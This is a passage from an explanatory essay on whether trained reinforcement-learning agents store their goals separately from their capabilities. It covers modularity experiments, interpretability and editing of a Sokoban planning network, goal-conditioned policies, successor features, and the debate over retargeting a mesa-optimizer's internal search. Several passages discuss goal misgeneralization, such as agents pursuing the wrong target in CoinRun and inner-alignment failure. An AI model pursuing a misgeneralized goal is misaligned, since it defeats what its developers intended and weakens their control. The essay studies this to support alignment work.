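where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. With this goal throughout, evolution typically found compact circuits of 10 gates with no clear parts. When the AND changed to OR and back every 20 generations, the circuits had 11 gates in three modules, two that computed XOR and one that computed AND or OR. Evolution also reached a perfect solution in fewer generations. Goals that varied at random, with no shared sub-problems, usually produced neither effect.

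The 11-gate circuit comes close to a structural split between goal and capability. Its two XOR modules are like a capability that both goals need, and the third module determines what the circuit does with their results. Rewiring the third module switches the goal and leaves the XOR modules working. An agent trained only to reach the right-hand end of CoinRun levels never has to switch goals this way, so on this account its training doesn't reward a replaceable goal.

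### How well the idea has held up

A 2022 attempt to replicate the neural-network version of the 2005 experiments appeared to fail, though the team had not yet tried the logic-circuit version. In another researcher's small experiment, networks learned to combine two handwritten digits by a rule that either stayed fixed or kept changing. Changing the rule had a modest effect on measured modularity, but the experimenter considered the measure unsatisfactory.

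Results from biology are also mixed, and alternating goals are not always enough to produce modularity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated parasites whose evolution kept changing the target for their hosts' genes. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the relevant genes were involved in the contest.

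*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes a different cause of modularity. A single set of genes may have to produce several patterns of activity under different conditions, as in the different parts of a body, and modules keep those patterns from interfering with each other. The genes don't have to evolve again when conditions change, which makes this case closer to a trained policy with fixed weights.

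The key game is a small test of this second idea, because the target varies and one fixed network has to handle both keys. The agents still didn't develop a separate part for the target, though the connection penalty may have favoured a division by axis.

No one seems to have tested modularly varying goals directly in reinforcement learning. The nearest experiment is Brown and Young's two-stage training, which measured only the agents' preferences. Agents whose targets had included a wider variety of colours and shapes later pursued more kinds of object. The agents also partly kept their old preferences after the target changed, whereas in a network with a single replaceable goal, the second target should have replaced the first. This is evidence against a clean goal module in networks trained this way, but a single change of target may not be enough to produce such a module.

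### What a penalty can and can't show

Soligo and colleagues report that networks trained without their penalty had modules that were much less isolated than those of any network trained with it. Their results therefore show that a modular policy can play these games, with almost no loss of performance in the key game, but they provide little evidence about the policies that ordinary training produces.

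Penalizing connections can create modules almost regardless of the task. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012) compared networks evolved for performance alone with networks evolved for both performance and few connections. The second group was more modular, performed better and adapted faster when the same sub-problems had to be combined in a new way. But even among randomly generated, unselected networks, those with few connections tended to be modular. Many non-modular networks with more connections also performed well, which helps explain why selection for performance alone doesn't lead to modules.

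Researchers can also decide before training where in a network a capability should go. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by masking the training signal so that chosen examples change only chosen parts of the network. A goal module made this way would show that a network can work with its goal and capabilities separated. It would not be evidence that CoinRun agents have this separation, because the researchers would have imposed it.

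Weak modularity that arises unaided is also hard to interpret because it may not lead to specialization. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) varied how strongly two parts of a simple network were connected and measured whether they specialized in different tasks. Three measures of specialization broadly agreed, and all showed it only when the structural separation between the parts was extreme. The modest departures from chance that Filan and colleagues found in image classifiers may therefore not affect function.

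A measurement can also miss modularity that is present. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examined networks trained on 11 tasks from cognitive science. In one type of network, most units contributed about equally to both compared tasks, so the networks looked non-modular. Dividing the activations by direction (weighted combinations of units) instead of by unit revealed one set of directions that mattered mainly for the first task and another that mattered mainly for the second.

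### The missing experiment

A first step would be to measure the 15 maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained, which are convenient because they differ in how far the cheese could be from the corner. Researchers could look for groups of channels in each network, compare them with groups found after shuffling the weights, and then damage each group and score where the mouse heads separately from its skill. They should repeat the damage with groups of directions instead of channels, and run the same search on untrained networks, as Lepori and colleagues did.

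Two features of these networks could mislead such a study. The actor and critic share their convolutional layers, so the clearest division might be between choosing moves and predicting reward. Measures based on connection strengths also ignore biases, the constants that units add to their weighted sums. A CoinRun agent's tendency to go right could lie partly in a bias that favours the "right" action, and grouping units by connection strength would not reveal that part.

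A second experiment would test whether varying the goal creates the split. Every maze would contain both cheese and a gem, and the reward would switch between them every few million steps, with nothing on the screen to show which one is currently rewarded. Other agents would train for just as long in the same mazes but would always be rewarded for reaching the cheese.

If alternating between goals separates the goal from navigation, each later switch should take less training and change fewer weights. Researchers could then copy only the changed weights from a network that seeks gems into an earlier copy of the same network that seeks cheese. The mouse should then go to the gem, even in mazes with long, unfamiliar routes, and copying the same number of other weights should not make it do so. If every switch changed weights throughout the network, or if the copied weights left the mouse unable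 to find its way, the goal would still be mixed up with navigation.

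## Networks that learned to plan: the Sokoban evidence

The maze network may only add up many small influences towards one move or another, which leaves no obvious place for a goal. A network that searches for a plan is a better candidate for a split between goal and capability, because a search needs a standard for judging plans, and one could in principle change that standard and keep the search. The best-studied network of this kind plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

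### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent earns 1 point for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

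In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network with 1.28 million parameters, whose design Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network learned from reward alone by an actor-critic method, with no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. Unlike the CoinRun and maze networks, it has a memory, because its three convolutional layers keep activations from one step to the next. It runs through these layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick.

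The agent's behaviour suggests planning. When it gets six extra steps to compute before its first move, it solves 81.3% of medium-difficulty levels, up from 76.6%. It also often walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that training encourages this.

### How a plan grows

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same design and looked for the plan inside it. For each square of the level, they used linear probes to predict whether a box would later be pushed off it, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's path. The probes for a square used only the 32 activations at that square in one layer, yet they did far better than probes that used the picture.

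These predictions, drawn as arrows on the level, mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow over successive ticks, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The network often drops a route that turns out to be blocked, or one that would send a second box to the same target.

In some test levels, the obvious first push puts a box on a target but blocks a corridor with another box and target at its far end. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time. When the corridor was 14 squares long, the agent needed three extra time steps to solve at least half. A longer corridor should cause this delay if the search has to work back from the far end.

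In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) returned to the 2024 network and found that they could read the arrows directly from individual channels, without probes. A high value in a "right" channel at some square means that a box on that square will be pushed right. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and classed 59 as path channels: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network can therefore plan to push one box to the right from a square soon and another box down from the same square later.

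A simplified equation shows how the weights build a route. It covers a single row of squares and leaves out turns and the rules for what each layer remembers:

R′(x) = a·R(x) + f·R(x − 1) + b·R(x + 1) + s(x) − k·D(x).

R(x) is the value of the "right" channel at square x, R′(x) is its next value, and a, f, b and k are positive weights. The terms do the following:

- a·R(x) keeps an existing arrow in place.
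- f·R(x − 1) extends a route forward. A box pushed right from one square lands on the next, where the agent can push it right again.
- b·R(x + 1) extends a route backward, from a square to the one the box could have come from.
- s(x) carries information about the level. It is positive at squares near boxes and targets, where routes start, and negative at walls and other places where they must stop.
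- k·D(x) weakens the arrow if a rival channel, here "down", is active at the same square.

Other weights let a route turn, but they are weaker, so a route generally continues straight until something blocks it. The negative value at the obstacle then spreads back along the route through the same weights that built it. This erases the route's last few squares and lets another route grow from an earlier fork. If two routes for a box are equally good, the one with slightly higher values suppresses the other.

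Finally, the network turns the boxes' routes into moves for the agent. The agent has to stand above a box to push it down, so one set of weights copies each "down" arrow for a box into the agent's channels, one square up. Other channels pick out the arrow at the agent's current square and pass it to the output.

Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension weights in four more networks trained from different random starts, and most of these networks also showed the suppression between directions. The result is therefore more secure than the one from Heist, which rested mainly on a single checkpoint. The account is still incomplete, because another 21 channels have no clear role, and the researchers can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving it by one square sometimes changes the plan.

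A 2026 follow-up, *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, fits the idea that the network builds its plans over time. It compared new Sokoban agents with and without memory, using about the same computation per step. The best agent with memory had four layers and earned more reward than the best one without memory, which had eight. Planning may not require memory, though, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network that has none.

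### Testing the arrows

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels matter by erasing what selected channels had carried over from earlier steps, while letting those channels recompute their values from a single observation. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

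They also edited the channels to make the agent choose a different next move, using 10,000 moves from ordinary play.

| Channels edited | Edit changed the move as intended |
|---|---|
| Next move, copied across the whole grid | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Paths of boxes and agent | 88.1% |
| Paths of boxes | 86.3% |
| Paths of the agent | 53.2% |

The first two rows provide little evidence about planning, because those channels come just before the output. The box paths provide more. The agent's paths score lower partly because the test included moves where the agent was pushing a box, and its paths matter only when it isn't.

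A single changed move doesn't show that the agent follows a different plan. Bush and colleagues tested whole plans, in 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path and 200 where it could push one box a short or a long way. At chosen squares they changed the activations g to

g′ = g + w,

where w is the list of 32 numbers that a probe had learned for a particular prediction. On the short route they added the list for "never" at every step, and at the start of the long route they added the list for the right direction. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

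| Layer edited | Long path for the agent | With random lists | Long route for a box | With random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random lists succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. Since the edit covers the whole short route, almost any disturbance there might send the agent along the long one. The learned lists still did much better, particularly in the third layer. The edited agent filled in the rest of the long route, although the researchers had marked only its first square.

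Another test used 200 levels with the corridor trap. The agent solved none of them without extra time to compute. Adding an arrow that pointed into the corridor, or one that moved the box out of the way, let it solve levels it otherwise failed. How well each arrow worked depended on which layer the researchers edited.

To test how the network erases bad routes, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values at obstacles positive. In one large level, the network then planned a route straight through a wall. Across 512 levels, the edit prevented the neighbouring part of a route from fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels also have other uses, such as suppressing rival directions.

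### A new plan is not a new goal

All of these edits changed the agent's plan or its next move, and none gave it a different kind of goal. In the tests with two routes, an edit counted as a success only if the agent put every box on a target, so the agent pursued the same goal by a worse route. In the corridor levels, it pursued the same goal by a better route. For the car with a navigation system, this is like marking a road as closed, which changes the route but not the destination.

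Behaviour in one level may not distinguish a new plan from a new goal. Suppose an edit makes the agent push a box to the left side of the level instead of the right. The agent may have a new plan for reaching a target, or it may now have the goal of moving boxes to the left. Blocking the new route would help to tell which, because an agent with a new plan should look for another way to a target, while one with a new goal should look for another way to the left. Bush and colleagues added walls that blocked planned routes, and the unedited agent found other ways to the targets, but they didn't combine this test with their edits.

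*Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), the research organization FAR AI's announcement of the earlier study, describes the study as a first step towards detecting mesa-optimizers, understanding their goals and modifying either those goals or the planning. The published edits have so far changed only the planning.

### Where the preference for short routes comes from

Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless conclude that this network is a mesa-optimizer, which would require an internal objective as well as a search. They have good evidence of a search, but the objective is harder to locate. They propose that the path channels also act as a value function, because high values spread from targets, negative values spread from obstacles, and the network selects the stronger route. If so, the same numbers hold both the plan and its score. In slides on the same work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network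 that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues more cautiously call this "sort of a value function".

The score also differs from the training reward. The agent loses 0.1 points with each step, so a longer route should score lower, but the researchers found that the values in the path channels don't reflect a route's length. The agent usually takes short routes because they are the first to connect.

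To show this, they started the network with two partly built routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7. Each was two squares short of the target, and the agent chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter still two, the agent chose the shorter one.

It is therefore unclear whether the preference for short routes belongs to the goal or the capability. Short routes lose less reward, so the preference could be part of the goal, but it results from how quickly the search spreads. The forum version of *Pacing Outside the Box* cautioned that the network might not behave as a utility maximizer, and the preference supports that caution because it depends on which route connects first. Even a search that works well doesn't guarantee that the network stores its objective separately.

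### Targets as inputs, and what is built in

The target positions are an input to the search. They enter the equation only through s(x), and the weights that extend routes are the same at every square. This explains why the agents can cope with levels unlike those in training. Bush and colleagues found that their network formed plans in levels with five or six boxes and targets, and even in levels with no agent, although it sometimes lost those plans later.

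Eight of the 96 channels mostly mark the positions of targets, and some of the eight also mark boxes or the agent. Writing a false target into these channels might make the agent push a box to an ordinary floor square, but neither study reports trying this. The edit would resemble writing a false cheese location into the maze network. Interpreting it as a false belief would be even more natural here, because the Sokoban network uses a target's position both to start routes backward from it and to stop routes from running past it.

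However, the agent's weights fix what it does with boxes and targets. Some weights start routes at boxes and targets, and others turn a box's route into the moves needed to push it. Bush and colleagues call the result a domain-specific planning algorithm. It can take any arrangement of boxes and targets as input, but it has no obvious place to enter a goal such as "reach the far corner without moving any box".

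A simpler network has the same limitation. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network trained on pictures of 9 by 9 mazes to draw the path between two marked squares. It also worked on a 33 by 33 maze, apparently by ruling out dead ends until only the path was left. The network can connect any two squares, so the destination is an input, but the post describes the network's range of possible goals as very limited.

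The Sokoban network provides some evidence for the capability half of a structural split. On grids much larger than those in training, the routes it plans fade before they connect. Taufeeque and colleagues scaled up the weights that update its memory by a factor of 1.2, but not those that read the picture, and the network then solved a 40 by 40 level it had previously failed. They had to replace its output layers with a small classifier because the originals accept only the training size. Scaling the weights improved the agent's planning and left its goal the same. But a factor of 1.4 could trap the plan in a loop, and nobody has shown that changing a different set of weights can alter the goal without harming the planning.

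The known mechanism suggests a way to test for such weights. Researchers could remove the connections through which targets start and stop routes, but keep the channels that mark the targets' positions. If the agent still pushed boxes skilfully but no longer towards targets, those connections would carry at least part of the goal. Researchers could then connect the path channels to the signal for another object. If the agent pushed boxes to that object in unfamiliar levels, and found new routes when walls blocked its first one, it would have a new kind of goal and the same ability to plan.

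## Networks built to take the goal as a separate input

Researchers studying the CoinRun, maze and Sokoban networks have to search for a goal that training may never have stored separately. Other networks are designed to take the goal as a separate input, which makes them a useful comparison. If goal and capability stay partly mixed even in these, a clean split is less likely in a network not designed for one.

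### Policies with a slot for the goal

A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), chooses an action a from the current situation s and a goal g, which is usually a description or picture of the situation the agent should bring about. The goal varies during training, and the same weights have to work for every goal. To give the agent a different goal, one changes g and leaves the weights alone.

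The extra input only helps if the network is trained on enough different goals. If the goal were the top-right corner in every training example, g would carry no information, and the network could learn to ignore it and always go to that corner.

The way the goal is described also matters. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) sets two requirements for a goal code. Sufficiency requires that a policy given the code instead of the original description can still act optimally. Noise invariance requires that two pictures of the same goal get the same code if they differ only in irrelevant details, such as the background.

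Park and colleagues propose describing a goal by how many steps away it is from every possible situation. In a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, the code for cell 1 is (0, 1, 2, 3, 4) and the code for cell 5 is (4, 3, 2, 1, 0). An agent in cell 3 that receives the code for cell 1 goes left, because cell 2 is one step from the goal and cell 4 is three steps from it. Park and colleagues prove that such a code is sufficient in general. It is also invariant to noise, provided that every picture belongs to exactly one underlying situation, because the distances depend on how the environment works and not on how the goal looks.

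Most tasks have too many situations to list, so a network learns to estimate the distances. It turns the situation into one list of numbers and the goal into another, multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The goal's list, which has at most 256 numbers, then becomes the input to a separately trained policy.

Park and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to walk through mazes, dribble a ball or handle objects, all trained from recorded data. Over 13 tasks, the first training algorithm had an average success rate of 41% with the new code and 34% with the raw description of the goal. The average was also higher with the code for the other two algorithms, at 39% compared with 33% for one and 23% compared with 20% for the other. The code did not help on every task. In ball dribbling, for example, the first algorithm succeeded 47% of the time with the raw description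 and 31% with the code.

To test goals unlike those in training, the researchers added random noise to the goal descriptions in three environments. Performance held up better with the new code than with the raw descriptions. But this is a mild test because the noisy goals were still of a familiar kind, so it doesn't show whether the policy could pursue a kind of goal it had never trained on.

### Skill inside the goal code

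The goal code in these networks contains much more than a destination. In a maze, a list of distances from every square to the goal amounts to a solution of the maze for that goal, since the policy only has to step to the neighbouring square with the lowest number. Most of the route-finding happens before the policy receives its goal. This is a milder form of Armstrong and Mindermann's construction in which the reward function contains all the skill and the planner just picks the action with the highest reward.

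An experiment by Park and colleagues supports this reading. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a button switches the colour of that button and its neighbours, and the agent has to reach a given pattern. The researchers encoded each pattern as its exact distances from 64 random patterns. Every pattern had its own code, so the code identified the goal no better than the pattern itself did. Agents still learned faster and solved more puzzles with the code. The gain must have come from the code's information about how the puzzle works, although the researchers used the code for both the current pattern and the goal.

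Some of the capability has to come from outside the goal code. In the main method, the policy learns from a second, more flexible estimate of value, which the researchers train separately from the distances. When they left this out and derived the policy from the estimated distances, results were worse in five of six tasks. They explain that a four-legged robot's position may be enough to describe its goal, but a policy that walks there also needs the angles of its joints. Control of the legs therefore depends on what the agent learns in the second stage. This stage is separate from the goal code, but the two do not divide into a capability and a goal, because the goal code also contains information about routes.

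Encoding the goal separately can also make a network less capable. In two picture-based versions of the button puzzle, every method that did this had a 0% success rate. A network that received the current picture and the goal picture stacked together succeeded 22% of the time on the smaller puzzle and 65% on the larger one. When the researchers kept the same basic method but had it process the two pictures separately, its success rate also fell to 0%. Stacking probably helps because the first layer can compare each button with its intended colour.

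### Rewards as adjustable weights

Another design separates the reward from predictions about what will happen. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, suppose that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features:

r = φ·w,

where φ is a list of measurable facts about the step and w says how much each is worth. One feature might be drinking water and another eating food. When an animal gets thirsty, the weight on water rises, but the facts about where water is stay the same.

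The value of an action is the expected total of future rewards, discounted for delay. Since w is the same at every step, it can be taken out of the sum:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + … ] = ψ^π(s, a)·w.

Here φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the features of successive steps, and ψ^π(s, a) gives the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows policy π. These totals are called successor features. An agent that has learned them can immediately evaluate π under a new reward by multiplying them by a new w.

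This looks like the purest form of the split, with the goal in w and knowledge of the world in ψ. Barreto and colleagues describe the design as decoupling the environment's dynamics from its rewards. However, ψ also depends on the policy π. It predicts what will happen if the agent keeps behaving as it does now, and the agent learned that behaviour for its old goal.

### Moving the coin in a corridor

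The five-cell corridor illustrates the difficulty. An episode ends when the agent enters cell 1 or cell 5, and the discount is 0.9. There are two features, one for entering each end cell. The reward was in cell 5 during training, so w was (0, 1) and the agent learned to go right from every cell. Its successor features describe what happens if it takes one step in either direction and then always goes right.

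Now the reward moves to a coin in cell 1, and w becomes (1, 0). The table's third column gives each move's new value, calculated from the old successor features. The fourth column gives the same calculation for an agent that learned to always go left.

| Cell | Move | Value if the agent then always goes right | Value if the agent then always goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Left | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Right | 0 | 0.81 |
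| 3 | Left | 0 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Right | 0 | 0.73 |
| 4 | Left | 0 | 0.81 |
| 4 | Right | 0 | 0 |

The new weights work from cell 2, where one step left reaches the coin, so the agent goes left. From cells 3 and 4, both moves have a value of 0, because an agent that steps left and then goes right forever never reaches cell 1. The agent has exactly the right goal and accurate predictions, but no basis for preferring either direction.

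The agent could relearn its successor features under its improved policy, which now goes left from cell 2. Stepping left from cell 3 would then lead to the coin, and after another round of relearning the agent would also go left from cell 4. Each round would teach it to reach the coin from one cell farther away, even though nothing about the corridor has changed.

*Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reached a similar conclusion from experiments. Reusing successor features for a new reward made learning much faster, but the features depended on the policy they were learned for. The paper therefore describes them as unsuitable for transfer between tasks with different optimal policies, which is the kind of transfer people usually want.

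### A library of policies

Barreto and colleagues deal with this by keeping several policies. Given a new w, the agent evaluates every policy in its library and takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψ^πᵢ(s, a)·w.

When the library contains both "always right" and "always left", the agent in the corridor uses the last column of the table and goes left from cells 3 and 4.

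If the values are exact, the combined policy is never worse than any policy in the library, and it can be better than all of them. Suppose each end of the corridor holds a coin. Always going left takes three steps to reach a coin from cell 4, and always going right takes three steps from cell 2. The combined policy goes to the nearer coin from both cells, which neither original policy does.

But the library can only combine what its policies already do. If the coin were two cells up a side passage that neither policy ever enters, an agent at the junction would again find that every move had a value of 0. A second theorem limits the loss on a new goal. With exact values, the loss is at most

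(2 / (1 − γ)) · φ_max · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖,

where φ_max is the greatest length of the feature list and the last factor is the distance from the new weights to the nearest ones the agent has trained on. The bound captures the idea that an agent should do well on goals close to familiar ones, but it is loose. For the agent that has only learned to go right, it comes to about 28, when the most the agent could lose is 1.

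In a simulated set of four rooms, agents collected some kinds of object and avoided others while the objects' values changed 250 times. The library method earned more than twice the average reward of an earlier method for reusing old policies. In another test, a simulated arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions and also improved on the other 8. However, its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already described the untrained goals for it.

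*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that successor features need reward features defined in advance, and that these may miss important aspects of the environment. If an agent's features recorded deaths and distance travelled but not coins, no choice of w would make it seek the coin.

A separate, replaceable reward therefore doesn't make an agent's skill independent of its goal. The agent learned about the corridor through behaviour that served the old goal, and it knew least about the places that behaviour never reached. Something similar may explain why edits to the maze network sent the mouse more reliably to some places than to others. An agent that had learned what each move does, and could search through sequences of moves, could reach a coin in any cell, but successor features summarize only what happens under particular policies.

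### Judging whether a target can be reached

Some agents choose their own intermediate goals. A part of the agent called a generator proposes situations to aim for, and the agent picks one and tries to reach it. Generators sometimes propose situations that the agent can't reach, and Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, distinguish two kinds. Some could never occur, such as a picture of the game with no player in it, and others are possible but can't be reached from the agent's current situation. In their test game, the agent must collect a sword and a shield before it fights a monster, and it can't drop either, so once it has the sword, every situation without the sword is out of reach.

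To catch such proposals, they add an evaluator that learns to estimate how many steps the agent would need to reach a target. After each move, training moves its estimate for the old situation towards one more than its estimate for the new one. The count is zero when the agent reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends first. The agent can then reject targets it is unlikely to reach.

Agents usually learn about targets from situations they have already reached, so they don't train on impossible targets. The evaluator therefore also trains on targets the generator proposes and on situations from other episodes of the same level.

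Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), includes this work and discusses Langosco and colleagues' distinction between goal and capability failures. Zhao calls the distinction "a sensible abstraction from a behavioral standpoint" but argues that better judgement of feasibility should reduce both kinds of failure. An agent that rejects impossible targets is less likely to pursue a bad one, which reduces goal failures. To judge whether it can reach a target, an agent also has to understand its own abilities, so an agent with better judgement is more capable.

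The experiments support part of this argument. In an agent called Skipper, trained on 50 levels of the sword-and-shield game, about 3% of the generator's proposals were impossible and another 5% were out of reach at the time. With the evaluator, Skipper judged more accurately which targets it could reach, chose unreachable ones less often and won more of 80 unfamiliar levels. The evaluator also improved another planning agent, LEAP. But Zhao did not count goal failures and capability failures separately, so the claim that both fell is inferred from the design and the overall success rate.

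They would be hard to count separately, because feasibility depends on the agent's policy as well as on the target and the starting point. A skilled agent may be able to cross a field of lava to a target that a clumsy agent can't reach. If the clumsy agent heads for it and dies, one could say that it chose a bad goal or that it lacked the skill to pursue a good one. The agents in the keys-and-chests game that tried to collect the pictures of their own keys are a similar case, and a feasibility check might have stopped them.

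The same check would not have helped in CoinRun, because the agent that runs past the coin can reach the right-hand end of the level. Misjudging feasibility can cause both failures when an agent aims for something it can't reach, but in the best-known cases of goal misgeneralization, the agent reaches the wrong target without difficulty.

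## Proposals to retarget an AI's internal search

A goal-conditioned agent takes its goal as an input, so changing that input changes its target. Some AI safety researchers hope to retarget systems that have no such input by finding where training has put the goal and writing a new one there. John Wentworth made an influential proposal of this kind, "Just Retarget the Search", in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022).

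### The argument and its assumptions

Researchers often divide the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a good target, and inner alignment means making sure the trained system actually pursues it. Goal misgeneralization is a failure of inner alignment. Wentworth argues that with good enough tools for reading a network's internals, developers could set the target directly. He makes two assumptions:

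- The system has an internal concept of something suitable to aim at, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction). This would follow from some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, that different minds trained in the same world arrive at much the same concepts.
- The system develops a general-purpose search, which accepts any goal from a wide range and returns a plan for reaching it. Here Wentworth relies on Hubinger and colleagues' argument that training may produce mesa-optimizers.

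Developers would then find the concept and the search process, and set or rewire the search to aim at the concept. In the car with a navigation system, they would find the car's own code for "hospital", find the destination field, and enter the code there.

Only the search assumption needs an interventional split. For example, a mouse could have an accurate concept of a gem, and use it to steer around gems, without having any part that could send it to one. The split also has to be broader than the maze edits showed, because the search must accept whatever target the developers choose. The edit has to change what the system aims for, whereas the edits to the cheese signal probably changed only where the mouse "believed" the cheese to be. A structural split would make the search easier to find, but the proposal doesn't require one.

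Wentworth claims that retargeting eliminates the inner alignment problem if both assumptions hold, whereas more complicated schemes tend to move it to another part of the plan. He concedes that developers probably wouldn't find a ready-made concept to use as the target, and would have to write the target out in the system's internal vocabulary. They would have to learn by experiment which targets are easy to express in that vocabulary (he guesses that "what the user intends" is easier than "human values"). They would probably also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before it had fully formed, so that a system with the wrong goal didn't emerge first.

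Wentworth considers these details fairly straightforward. He is more worried that the method leaves outer alignment unsolved. He doesn't think it is robust enough for a superintelligence, which could still be a disaster if its target were slightly wrong.

Either assumption could also be false. Wentworth answers that many other alignment schemes would then have problems too, and suggests that a system without general-purpose search might not be very dangerous. But a system made up of many specialized skills might be dangerous and still have no goal that anyone could replace.

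### The cost of searching

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted that the systems people care about will contain a retargetable search. He considered the idea that they will a very specific and weakly supported claim about how intelligence works. Search is also inefficient compared with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that point to good options without examining all of them. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, but it might compare ten, or a million, and pick the best. Most of the work would then go into producing those plans, so changing how the model picks among them might not help.

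Suppose a mouse's network generates ten routes, all leading towards the top right of the maze, and follows the one that ends nearest the cheese. If someone changes the rule to "nearest the bottom-left corner", the mouse will follow whichever of the ten routes ends nearest that corner, but it will still go towards the top right.

Wentworth thought this objection treated search as listing complete plans and discarding the bad ones. He explained what he meant in a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). Someone planning a trip to the shops doesn't compare whole plans. They start with the tightest constraint, such as finding a free hour, and then pick a shop near wherever they will be at that time. Standard route-finding algorithms don't list whole routes either. One of them, A*, extends partial routes, beginning with the most promising. In a maze,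 it could rank each square x by

f(x) = d(x) + ‖x − g‖,

where d(x) is the length of the best route found so far from the start to x, and ‖x − g‖ is the straight-line distance from x to the goal g. The algorithm explores squares with a low f first. The straight-line distance is the heuristic.

Shah replied that he had meant to include such algorithms. Retargeting A* requires changing the heuristic as well as the goal, and he expects the heuristics of powerful systems to be very specific to their setting and goal. Even someone who knew exactly what goal the system should have might not know how to write a heuristic for that goal.

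Wentworth answered that heuristics can be generated by general methods, such as relaxation. Relaxation means ignoring some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem, and using that solution as a guide to the full problem. If one ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line, which gives the heuristic in the formula. Changing g then changes both the goal and the heuristic.

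He also argued that many heuristics depend on the environment and not on the goal. Someone with little free time benefits from looking for a free slot first, whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a holiday. Goals in the same environment share constraints such as time, money and the laws of physics, so a heuristic based on those constraints will help with many goals. Stored solutions to common subproblems are useful for the same reason.

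Relaxation shows that general methods for producing heuristics exist, but not that training produces them. Leon Lang noted under Wentworth's follow-up that "relax the problem" isn't a clear instruction either, because one has to know how to break a problem down before relaxing it. A network might learn something much less flexible, such as estimates of each square's distance in steps from the top-right corner. These estimates would guide a search to the corner very well, but they contain no g to change. A critic trained on a single reward is a fixed heuristic of this kind. Much of the disagreement between Shah and Wentworth is about whether a trained network's heuristics would be more like the formula or the fixed estimates.

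### Why training might produce a general search

Wentworth gives two main reasons to expect general-purpose search in trained systems. First, training tends to favour compact solutions, and if a system meets many different problems, one general procedure takes up less space than many special ones. Second, search works well when it can call itself on subproblems. Planning a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento helps with planning one to Seattle, and a search that accepts any destination can do both. By this argument, even an agent rewarded only for reaching cheese could benefit from a replaceable goal, because it could aim at a series of squares on the way to it.

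Thane Ruthenis added a third reason in the comments, which Wentworth accepted. Agents in the real world often face new situations, so they can't have memorized the right response.

Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that training doesn't select for internal search, said the follow-up had substantially changed his mind. But he rejected the argument from compactness. He argued that training with a penalty on large weights favours small weights, not short descriptions. If it favoured compact solutions, he said, it should be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but performance drops sharply after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that he saw hints in some of his own mathematics that favouring small weights and favouring short descriptions might be roughly equivalent, and that he saw no reason to expect tenfold compression.

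If Vendrov is right, the preference for small weights could even make a replaceable goal less likely. In Kashtan and colleagues' model of evolution, a penalty on squared weights favoured the solution that mixed its two inputs over the one that kept them apart. Vendrov also thought the argument from subproblems applied only to recurrent networks, which would exclude the networks that play CoinRun and the maze game.

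### Which goal to replace

Even if a system contains a retargetable search, changing the search's current goal might accomplish little, because the system may set a new goal a moment later. Shah described two designs that Wentworth might have in mind.

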